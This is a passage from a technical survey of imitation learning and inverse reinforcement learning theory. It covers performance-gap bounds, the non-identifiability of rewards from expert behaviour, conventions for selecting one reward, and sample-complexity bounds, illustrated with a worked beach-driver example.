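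$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\, 3 \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \lVert d^{\pi} - d^{\pi^E} \rVert_1 \;+\; \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)\,/\,M}\right) \right],$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the price of not being able to act like the expert. If $\gamma$ = 0.99 and the closest policy is 0.01 away, that price is up to 3 out of a possible 100. The method is impractical, because a thousand candidate policies already make about half a million pairs, and a neural network can represent vastly more policies than that.

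To get a practical algorithm, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add an assumption. The learner doesn't have to be able to copy the expert's actions, but whenever its current policy could be improved in the states that she visits, some policy in its class must achieve most of the improvement. The worst shortfall, over all current policies in the class and all rewards in $\mathcal{R}$, is the completeness error $\varepsilon_\Pi$. Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between choosing a reward that separates the expert from the learner and improving the policy for that reward. During training it starts the learner in states taken from the demonstrations, which saves it from having to find them by exploring. With unlimited expert data, $T$ rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the performance gap is at most

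$$H\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{T}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in each policy improvement.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the first term grows only linearly with H if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays constant. But no policy can lose more than H in total, so a linear bound can still be uninformative, as it is when $\varepsilon_\Pi$ = 1. With H = 100, $\varepsilon_\Pi$ = 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.0005, the first two terms are 5 each, which would be useful. The theorem gives no way to check whether $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is that small for a given robot.

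Their experiments also show that the expert's states can be the wrong place to start practising. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze, but a barrier blocked the expert's route. Starting the robot along that route didn't help, because it couldn't get from there to an open one. Of the algorithms that practised in the maze, only GUITAR succeeded, starting from states that another policy had visited on an open route. In another test, they changed the lengths of the learner's limbs and the range of its joints. Starting from states recorded with the learner's own body sped up learning, while cloning did poorly.

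### Shared assumptions

All of these results compare the learner with the expert under the same dynamics. Feature expectations depend on both the policy and the dynamics, so a policy that matches the expert's under one set of transition probabilities may not match them under another. For example, turning left matches the driver exactly before the roadworks but is the wrong choice after them.

The distribution of starting states must also stay the same. The return is an average over them, so the performance gap can be small even if the learner behaves very poorly from a rare starting state. If the learner later begins most episodes in that state, the bound no longer applies. Even GUITAR, which trains from other states, has a guarantee only for the usual starting states.

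Finally, the true reward has to be in the class the theorem assumes. Foster and colleagues assume only a limit on the total reward, but the other methods need the right features or the right set of candidate rewards. Small departures do limited harm. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, if the features express the reward to within 0.01 per step, the error adds at most 2 to the loss when $\gamma$ = 0.99. A missing feature can do much more harm. Suppose two left-hand roads have the same chance of reaching the beach, but one passes a school and the driver always takes the other. A learner that counts only beach hours and jam hours could match her feature expectations perfectly while driving past the school on every trip. A cloned policy would avoid the school because it copies her choice of road, whatever her reason.

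## How much of the reward does behaviour reveal, even with unlimited data?

Bounds on the performance gap don't tell us how much a learner can infer about the reward from demonstrations. Suppose the learner has seen enough demonstrations to know the expert's policy exactly, and also knows the dynamics and the discount factor $\gamma$. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward then can't come from a lack of data.

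### A soft-optimal expert

Let $\beta$, the temperature, be the weight that a soft-optimal expert gives to the entropy bonus. A higher temperature makes her choices more random. Let $V(s)$ be the most she can expect from state $s$ onwards, including the bonus, and let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ be the value of taking action $a$ first, where $s'$ is the next state. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out, two equations then describe her:

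$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking the logarithm of the second equation and substituting for $Q$ gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The learner knows the first term on the right but not $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be any function of the state. If we pick any $V$ and give the expert the reward from the formula, then $Q(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $V(s)$, because the probabilities add up to 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the first equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the expert's value function under this reward and $\pi$ is her soft-optimal policy.

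A reward has $SA$ entries. The policy has only $S(A-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $S$ dimensions of the reward remain undetermined. On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells with four actions, unlimited data would determine 49,152 of the reward's 65,536 dimensions.

Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ for some function $c$ of the state. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It works like a loan that the expert renews at every step: she receives $c(s)$ now and owes $c(s')$ at the next state, where she takes out a new loan of exactly that size. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the first advance:

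$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[ c(s_t) - \gamma\, c(s_{t+1}) \right] = c(s_0).$$

Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and none of the expert's choices can reveal the loan.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows a further ambiguity when the reward may also depend on the next state. If the left road leads to the beach with probability 0.8, a bonus of 1 for arriving there has the same effect on the expert's behaviour as a bonus of 0.8 for choosing the road. She decides before she knows where she will end up, so only the average bonus affects her choice.

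Behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward either. Doubling both the reward and $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged, so the learner can infer only their ratio. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) therefore sets $\beta$ to 1. It also treats $\gamma$ as known, because estimating $\gamma$ from choices requires further assumptions.

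Even unlimited data doesn't reveal why the expert's choices are random. Economists use a model called dynamic discrete choice, in which people have no taste for randomness but their preferences fluctuate from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. Kang proves that, with a standard distribution for these fluctuations, this model predicts exactly the same behaviour as one in which people do have a taste for randomness. A driver who leaves the beach one hour in five may like variety, or she may sometimes have an errand in town.

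### Two rewards for one policy

Suppose the driver spends each hour either at the beach or in town, and can stay or drive to the other place. Let $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 1. In both places, she has a 0.8 probability of choosing the action that puts her at the beach for the next hour. The table gives two rewards that produce this policy.

| | Beach, stay | Beach, drive | Town, stay | Town, drive |
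|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward A ($V$ = 0 in both places) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Reward B ($V$ = 17.63 at the beach, 16.09 in town) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |

Watching the driver cannot show whether she has Reward A or Reward B, however long we watch. Under Reward B she enjoys every hour at the beach, while under Reward A she has no reason to prefer one place to the other and acts only on the immediate penalty for each action.

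Rewards A and B still give the same difference in return between two policies. From the beach, staying forever returns 15.4 under Reward B, and driving back and forth every hour returns 8.1. Under Reward A, the returns are −2.2 and −9.5. The difference is 7.3 both times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this holds for any two policies and any two rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues use the result to put confidence intervals on such differences without first choosing a reward. So if the expert really is soft-optimal, potential shaping does no harm in the environment where the learner observed her. It can do harm under new dynamics, because $\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ changes and the shaping terms may no longer cancel.

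Reward A is the logarithm of the policy. We can always set $V$ to zero, so $\beta \log \pi$ fits any policy that gives every action some probability. A learner that clones such a policy therefore already has a reward under which the clone is soft-optimal.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. Even if the driver chose where to go by drawing cards, the learner could find a reward that explained her choices perfectly. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state is soft-optimal for some reward, so behaviour can disprove the assumption of soft optimality only if the learner also restricts the reward.

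### A strictly optimal expert

An expert who maximises return alone reveals less. If she takes an action, its value must equal $V(s)$. If she never takes it, its value may fall short of $V(s)$ by some amount $L(s,a) \geq 0$. Solving for the reward gives the explicit form of the feasible reward set:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - L(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi^E(a|s) = 0\}.$$

The last factor is 1 for actions the expert never takes and 0 for the rest. Metelli and colleagues use the finite-horizon version, which they credit to Lindner and colleagues (2022). That version has no discounting, $V$ and $L$ can differ at every step, and $V$ is zero after the last step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, neither $V$ nor $L$ can exceed the number of steps left.

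This set is larger because of $L$, since $V$ is free for both kinds of expert. When a soft-optimal driver picks one action four times as often as another, the learner knows that the second is worse by exactly $\beta \ln 4$. When a strictly optimal driver never picks the second action, it could be equally good or worse by any amount. With two places and two actions, a reward is a point in a four-dimensional space. The rewards that fit the soft-optimal driver form a two-dimensional plane, while those that fit a driver who always heads for the beach fill a four-dimensional wedge, because her policy only implies inequalities between actions. If a strictly optimal driver randomises between actions, they must be equally good, and Metelli and colleagues point out that the exact probabilities carry no further information.

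The extra freedom can change how policies rank. Suppose the driver always heads for the beach and gets a reward of 1 for each hour there. Starting in town, driving every hour would return 4.7 and never driving would return 0. If driving away from the beach also carries a penalty of 10, heading for the beach is still optimal, but driving every hour returns −42.6, worse than never driving. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that pairs of rewards like this exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. A learner that can't carry out the optimal policy, such as a robot with the wrong joints, therefore can't rely on an inferred reward to choose the best policy it can carry out.

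Skalse and colleagues narrow the set by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least occasionally, even when several are tied. If she never takes an action, it must then be strictly worse than the ones she takes, which rules out the zero reward. All the remaining rewards have the same optimal policies. Without this assumption, the optimal policies may differ between rewards in the set, because the set then includes the zero reward.

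### Places the expert never goes

So far the learner has known the expert's policy in every state, but demonstrations show it only in the states she visits. A soft-optimal expert takes every available action with some probability, so unlimited demonstrations eventually cover every state reachable from the starting point, whereas a strictly optimal expert may never enter most of those states.

A driver who starts at the beach and always stays there never shows what she would do in town. Suppose the beach gives a reward of 1 an hour, so that staying is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The town might give 5 an hour, worth 50 in total, if the drive there has a reward of −35 or lower. The trip is then worth at most −35 + 0.9 × 50 = 10, so staying at the beach is still optimal. A learner that adopted this reward and started in town would never leave. Skalse and colleagues show more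 generally that rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the actions that lead there must have rewards low enough to explain why the expert stays away.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Much of this ambiguity comes from letting every action have its own reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula for a soft-optimal expert has to give the same answer for any two actions $a$ and $b$, so

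$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \gamma \left( \mathbb{E}[V(s') \,|\, s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \,|\, s,b] \right).$$

The expert's choices now directly determine differences in $V$. In the example, $\ln 4 = 0.9\,(V(\text{beach}) - V(\text{town}))$, so the difference is 1.54. Reward B is therefore the only state-based reward that fits, up to an additive constant.

Whether this works elsewhere depends on the environment. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues give an exact condition. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. Her policy determines the state-based reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The condition fails if, for example, daytime states lead only to night-time states and vice versa. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to every daytime reward and subtracting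 1 from every night-time reward would then change none of her decisions. For random dynamics, the actions also have to differ enough in where they lead.

Behaviour can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If the driver stays at the beach nine times in ten but leaves town only six times in ten, perhaps because she dislikes driving, no state-based reward fits. Restricting the reward to states also narrows it down much less when the expert is strictly optimal, because her behaviour still supplies only inequalities. The restriction can even make the inferred rewards sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose the left road reaches the beach 50.1% of the time and the right road 50%. A left turn then implies that the driver likes the beach at least as much as the jam, but a learner that estimates 49.9% for the left road will infer the reverse. Metelli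 and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a tiny error in the dynamics can shift the set of feasible state-based rewards by a distance of at least 1.

These conditions matter for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular algorithm that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and extracts a reward from that classifier. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software library, explains that the algorithm recovers a state-based reward up to a constant when transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably linked and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If the reward can depend on actions, it is again ambiguous up to potential shaping.

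A deadline can also help identify the reward. On the last step, the expert has no later decisions to plan for, so if the learner knows what each final state is worth, the expert's choices show how the immediate rewards of the actions compare. Her earlier choices then show how she weighs future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that her time-dependent policy determines the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same from step to step, she can reach every state, and different sequences of actions divide her time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. Observing the same expert in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the reward up to a constant.

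### Picking one reward by convention

If none of these restrictions is believable, a learner can still return a single reward by adding a rule that selects one. Economists often fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, at a known value such as zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this idea. For each state, the designer chooses reference probabilities $\mu(a|s)$ and a number $g(s)$, and requires that

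$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

Exactly one of the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert meets this requirement. The method for finding it, GenPQR, first estimates the policy with any suitable classifier. Taking $\beta$ = 1, it then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log \hat{\pi}(a|s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a'} \mu(a'|s')\, Q(s',a')\right],$$

which it can do by repeated regression. The reward is $Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a'|s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

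In the driver example, if staying is the anchor, with a reward of zero, then $Q$ is −2.23 for staying at the beach and −16.09 for leaving it. The reward for leaving the beach is the difference, −13.86. The same calculation gives a reward of 13.86 for leaving town.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead select, from the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the expert's long-run behaviour. The table compares the results with Reward B.

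| Reward | Beach, stay | Beach, drive | Town, stay | Town, drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward B | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying fixed at zero | 0 | −13.86 | 0 | 13.86 |
| Smallest average square | 0.29 | −0.47 | −1.16 | −0.40 |

All three produce the same policy. If Reward B is the driver's own, more data will bring each method closer to the reward in its own row of the table rather than to Reward B.

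The finite-sample guarantees have to be read with this in mind. For GenPQR, let $r_\mu$ be the reward that the rule selects. Let $e_\pi$ be the root-mean-square error in the estimated log-policy and $e_Q$ the error in solving for $Q$. Then

$$\lVert \hat{r} - r_\mu \rVert \;\leq\; \sqrt{C_1}\left[\, e_Q + \left(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_2}}{1-\gamma}\right) e_\pi \right].$$

The left side is also a root-mean-square error over the observed states and actions. $C_1$ is the largest ratio of $\mu$ to the expert's probabilities, and $C_2$ also accounts for how well the data cover the states that the reference actions lead to. With standard estimators and suitable function classes, both errors shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of observed transitions. But the multipliers can be large. In the driver example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both 5 if the data come from her long-run behaviour,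 so an error of 0.01 in the log-policy could become an error of 0.47 in the reward. A nearly deterministic expert also increases the error in the log-policy, because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate.

Belomestny and colleagues avoid the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their rule is an orthogonal projection, which never enlarges an error. If the second step uses the true dynamics and long-run frequencies, the squared distance between the estimate and the selected reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

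$$\tilde{O}\left(\beta^2\left[\Delta + \frac{(D + \ln(1/\delta))\,\tau}{M}\right]\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how well the best policy in the learner's class approximates the expert's, $D$ is the complexity of that class, and $\tau$ is the time the expert's behaviour takes to settle into its long-run pattern. A learner that has to estimate the dynamics makes additional errors, which are bounded separately.

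If $Q$ varies smoothly over a $d$-dimensional state space, with smoothness $\kappa$, the squared error falls as $M^{-2\kappa/(d+2\kappa)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $\kappa = 2$, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data in four dimensions and 16 times as much in twelve. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same rate, even if the learner knows the potential-shaping term. They describe their rule as selecting a representative of the compatible rewards, and don't claim it removes the ambiguity.

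Some algorithms make such a selection implicitly. IQ-Learn, for example, learns $Q$ and computes a reward from it. econirl shows that the part of IQ-Learn's objective that fits the policy does not change under potential shaping, so a penalty term determines which reward the algorithm returns.

A convention identifies the expert's reward if it happens to be true. If doing nothing is worth zero to her, anchoring on that action recovers her actual reward, given the right $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* met this condition because the simulated reward for the anchor action was zero by construction. With 40 actions, GenPQR's mean squared error stayed below 0.5. DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on observations of the anchor action for one of its steps, had an error above 4.

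Another experiment used noisy measurements of the reward instead of the convention. The learner received 2,500 trajectories of behaviour and a separate sample of states with these measurements, which let it estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 trajectories of measurements, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR using the anchor alone. The measurements gave the learner information about the level of reward in each state that the choices couldn't provide.

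## What do worst-case bounds on recovering rewards count?

A learner can estimate the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, and leave the choice of one until later. With limited data the estimate will be slightly wrong, and several theorems give the number of samples that bring it close to the true set. These theorems are hard to compare because the kind of sample counted and the error measured differ from one to the next.

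### From errors in the dynamics to errors in the reward

Metelli and colleagues measure an estimated set's error by its Hausdorff distance from the feasible set, which is the greatest distance from any reward in either set to the other set. Suppose a learner knows that the driver at the fork turns left, but estimates the left road's chance of reaching the beach as 0.7 when it is 0.8. Consider a reward of 1 for each beach hour, −1 for each jam hour, −0.2 for turning left and 1 for turning right. Under the true dynamics both turns return 1, so turning left is optimal and the reward is feasible. Under the learner's dynamics turning left returns only 0.6, so the learner's set excludes this reward. The nearest reward in that set is 0.2 away, with 0 for turning left and 0.8 for turning right. No reward in either set is further from the other set, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.2.

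An error of 0.1 in a probability has become an error of 0.2 in the reward, because the driver spends two hours wherever she arrives. More generally, let $p$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat{p}$ the estimated ones. When the learner knows the expert's policy, Metelli and colleagues prove that the distance is at most

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \max_{s,a,h} \,(H-h+1)\, \lVert p_h(\cdot|s,a) - \hat{p}_h(\cdot|s,a) \rVert_1,$$

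where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. In the example $\rho$ is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the bound is 0.75.

The proof uses the explicit form of the feasible set, in which each reward comes from a value function $V$ and a shortfall $L$ for the actions the expert never takes. It takes any feasible reward, keeps its $V$ and $L$, and replaces the true dynamics in the formula with the estimated ones. The new reward makes the expert optimal under the estimated dynamics. It differs from the old one only in the expected value of the next state, which changes by at most $\rho$ because $V$ can't exceed the number of steps left. The new reward may lie outside the permitted range $[-1, 1]$, but dividing it by $1+\rho$ brings it back into range without changing which policies are optimal. Together, the two changes move the reward by at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$.

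This argument works only if the reward can vary with the action and the step. Requiring the same reward at every step, like restricting rewards to depend only on the state, can make the set change abruptly. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics moves the set by at least 1/4. If the expert's action must also beat the others by a fixed margin, the estimated set can even be empty.

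For unrestricted rewards, we can use the bound to estimate how many samples the learner needs. To find the reward to within $\varepsilon$, the learner must know the transition probabilities to within roughly $\varepsilon/H$. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each probability. If the dynamics can differ at every step, there are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step to sample, so the total is on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$.

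### A lower bound on environment samples

Metelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better on every problem. Suppose an algorithm brings the Hausdorff distance below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ on every problem. If $\delta \leq 1/32$, $S \geq 9$, $A \geq 2$ and $H \geq 12$, then on at least one problem its expected number of samples is at least

$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{S}{5}\right).$$

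For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.03, this comes to about 6.8 million samples, or 850 for each combination of state, action and step. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and the corresponding bound is about 680,000 samples.

These are all environment samples, because the theorem gives the learner the expert's policy in advance.

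The two terms in the brackets come from two families of hard problems. The $\ln(1/\delta)$ term comes from a search for one unusual action. With the numbers above, the construction is equivalent to a driver arriving at one of 96 forks, in one of ten possible hours. Each fork has four roads, each road leads to the beach or to a jam with equal probability, and she stays where she arrives until the end. She always takes the same road. In some versions of the problem, one of the other three roads, at one fork and in one hour, leads to the beach with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5.

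This small difference matters if, for example, the driver hates the beach. Suppose she gets −1 for each beach hour, 1 for each jam hour, 1 for taking the unusual road and 0.6 for taking her usual one. With eight hours left, the unusual road returns 1 + 8 × (0.475 − 0.525) = 0.6. Her usual road also returns 0.6, so her choice is optimal. If the unusual road were an ordinary one, it would return 1 and her choice would be a mistake. The nearest feasible reward would then give 0.8 for each road. The feasible sets of the two versions are therefore at least 0.2 apart, and no estimate can be closer than 0.1 to both.

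The learner has to tell a probability of 0.525 from one of 0.5. The proof shows that this takes at least 424 samples of the road in question. To establish that there is no unusual road, the learner has to check all 2,880 places where one could be, which takes 1.2 million samples.

The $S$ term comes from problems in which a road can lead to many places. The expert's road leads to each of them with equal probability. Every other road makes half of the places slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The learner has to find out which half is which, because some rewards in the set give −1 to exactly a road's likelier places and 1 to the rest. Under such a reward, that road is as bad as it can be, so the expert could avoid it even if taking it earned a large immediate reward. A learner that mixes up the likelier and less likely places would get the size of that immediate reward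 wrong.

With $\bar{S}$ possible destinations, there are at least $2^{\bar{S}/5}$ patterns that differ in a fixed share of places. By Fano's inequality from information theory, identifying the right pattern takes information proportional to the logarithm of the number of patterns, and therefore to $\bar{S}$. Each road then needs a number of samples proportional to $S$, so the total grows as $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

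This additional factor of $S$ comes from estimating the whole set. For a single reward, the learner would need to estimate only the average value of the next state, which doesn't require accurate estimates of every probability. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021) compares the sets using one reference reward from each, and its bound grows with $SA$ instead of $S^2A$.

The figure of 6.8 million uses the theorem's formula as printed. However, the appendix proves the $S/5$ term only for horizons of at least 131, and the last step of that proof supports a constant at least 500 times smaller than the printed one. The other term holds for a horizon of 20 steps. That term alone gives about 550,000 samples in the theorem's formula, which is less than the 1.2 million above because the theorem simplifies the constants. These problems don't change how the bound scales with S,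 A, H and $\varepsilon$ once the horizon is long enough.

### Uniform sampling matches the bound

A simple algorithm, US-IRL, achieves the same growth rate:

1. Sample every combination of state, action and step once.
2. Estimate each transition probability by the share of samples in which that transition occurred.
3. For each combination, compute the largest reward error that the remaining uncertainty could cause.
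4. If the largest of these errors is above $\varepsilon$, return to step 1. Otherwise, return the feasible set for the estimated dynamics.

After $n$ samples of a combination, the error in step 3 is

$$2\sqrt{2}\,(H-h+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(SAH/\delta) + (S-1)\ln\left(e + \frac{en}{S-1}\right)}{n}}.$$

Together, the bound on the distance between the sets and a concentration inequality for estimated distributions show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm's error bound is at least as large as the true error everywhere. The algorithm then stops after $\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)\right)$ samples. It does not try to choose its samples cleverly, and in the worst case doing so would not help, because the unusual road could be anywhere.

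The two bounds match only in their rates. For the problem with 100 states, the upper bound is about 3.1 trillion samples, roughly 460,000 times the lower bound. Most of the difference comes from constants, and the rest from logarithms. The theorems therefore show how the number of samples needed grows, but not whether this problem needs millions or trillions. Someone planning an experiment would learn more from running the algorithm's stopping rule than from either formula.

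### When the learner must also query the expert

In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues also count the queries needed to learn the expert's policy. If the expert is deterministic, one query for each state and step reveals her whole policy, which makes 2,000 queries in the example. If she sometimes randomises, the learner has to find every action she ever takes, but not how often she takes each one.

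Missing a rare action leads to a large error. If the driver turns right one time in ten, the two turns must be equally good for her. A learner that has only seen her turn left will include in its feasible set a reward of 1 for left and −1 for right. The nearest reward that is actually feasible gives both turns 0, so the error is 1. Further samples of the dynamics can't correct this error.

To make the problem solvable, Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert takes each action either never or with at least some known probability $\pi_{\min}$. Even if the learner knows the dynamics, it then needs at least

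$$\frac{SH}{8\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

expert queries in the worst case, for any accuracy of 1/2 or finer. With $\pi_{\min}$ = 0.1, this is about 8,300 in the example. The part of the upper bound that covers the expert's policy is about 460,000. Neither figure depends on $\varepsilon$, because the learner has either seen an action or missed it. Both grow without limit as $\pi_{\min}$ approaches zero, so no finite number of queries is enough for an expert whose rarest actions can be arbitrarily rare.

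### Bounds that count trajectories

US-IRL can sample any state at will, whereas a driver on a real road can't choose to start in the middle of a traffic jam. The algorithm's guarantee also covers states that no policy ever reaches. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai) studies learners that only see whole trajectories, and changes the measure of error to suit this setting.

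Their learner estimates a reward mapping, which is the explicit formula for the feasible set treated as a function. It takes a pair $(V, L)$ and returns the corresponding reward. The estimated mapping uses estimated dynamics and an estimate of which actions the expert takes. To measure the error, Zhao and colleagues give both mappings the same pair and compare the two rewards that come out, $r$ and $\hat{r}$, through

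$$d^{\pi}(r, \hat{r}) = \max_h \; \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi} \left| V_h^{\pi}(s_h; r) - V_h^{\pi}(s_h; \hat{r}) \right|.$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy chosen for the evaluation, and $V_h^{\pi}(s; r)$ is its return from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards under reward $r$. The error of the mapping is the largest such difference over all pairs $(V, L)$. This error is measured in return and averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. If $\pi$ always turns left, a mistake about the reward for turning right doesn't affect the error.

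In the offline setting, the learner receives trajectories that another policy produced. At each step, the expert either gives the action she would have taken or says whether the recorded action is one she might take. The algorithm estimates the dynamics and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever data are scarce, so that with high probability the estimated reward never exceeds the true one for the same $V$ and $L$. Without the penalty, a learner that later optimised the reward might choose actions that look good only because the data contain few examples of them.

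For the full set of pairs, the algorithm needs $\tilde{O}(H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories when $\varepsilon$ is small. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is large if the recorded trajectories rarely visit the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. If the dataset consists of the expert's own demonstrations, $\pi$ is her policy, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\tilde{O}(H^3S^2/\varepsilon^2)$ demonstrations are enough. The guarantee covers only the states she visits, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that demonstrations leave the reward elsewhere almost unconstrained.

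In the online setting, the learner chooses its own actions and the expert gives feedback at every step. With $\tilde{O}(H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories, the error is small for every policy $\pi$ simultaneously.

Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order $H^2SC^*\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ offline and $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ online. They match the upper bounds, up to powers of H and logarithms, only if there are at least as many actions as states, and most problems have far more states than actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 10,000 offline and 500 online, ignoring logarithms.

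Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because their rates resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. But that comparison counts only trajectories, and in the online setting each 20-step trajectory also includes 20 expert queries, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need. If the expert is a person, answering those queries could easily be the main burden.

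### Choosing from a list of problems

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a much smaller lower bound by setting an easier task. Their learner is also given the expert's policy. From one trajectory through an environment with two actions and state-based rewards, it must identify which problem on a finite list produced the trajectory. In every problem, the expert's action leads to all states with equal probability, and the problems differ only in the effects of the other action. Each problem comes with a reward that makes the expert optimal in that problem and in no other on the list, so a learner that picks the wrong problem also gets a reward under which the expert is not optimal in the true one.

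When the list has as many problems as there are states, the learner is wrong at least half the time if the trajectory has no more than

$$(S-1)\left(\frac{\ln S}{2} - \ln 2\right)\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{S}{2(S-1)}}\right) + 1$$

steps. This grows as $S \log S$. For 100 states it is 47 steps. (Metelli and colleagues describe this result as a number of trajectories, but it limits the length of a single one.)

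Komanduru and Honorio also tested five algorithms on simulated problems with seven states and seven actions. They counted a trial as a success if the inferred reward produced the expert's policy. All five algorithms succeeded in fewer than half of trials when the number of samples was near or below a version of the bound, and began to improve only well above it. This fits the theorem but doesn't show that the bound is close to the number of samples needed.

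The table compares the bounds so far. For Metelli and colleagues, the upper and lower bounds have the same rate.

| Source | What it counts | What it measures | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | Environment samples from any state; expert's policy known | Largest error in any entry of the reward, over the whole feasible set | $H^3SA(\ln(1/\delta) + S)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Recorded trajectories with the expert's comments | Error in return for one chosen policy | At most $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$, at least $H^2SC^*\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ |
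| Zhao and colleagues, online | Trajectories the learner chooses, with the expert's comments | Error in return for every policy | At most $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, at least $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Komanduru and Honorio | Steps in one trajectory; expert's policy known | Chance of picking the wrong problem from a list | At least $S\log S$ |

### One expert query for every state

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, $S$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and dynamics are linear in $d$ known features, makes the number of samples depend on $d$ instead of $S$. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that this assumption helps estimate the feasible set only if the learner already knows the expert's policy. If the learner has to query the expert, it can need $S$ queries, even in a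 problem with one step and one feature.

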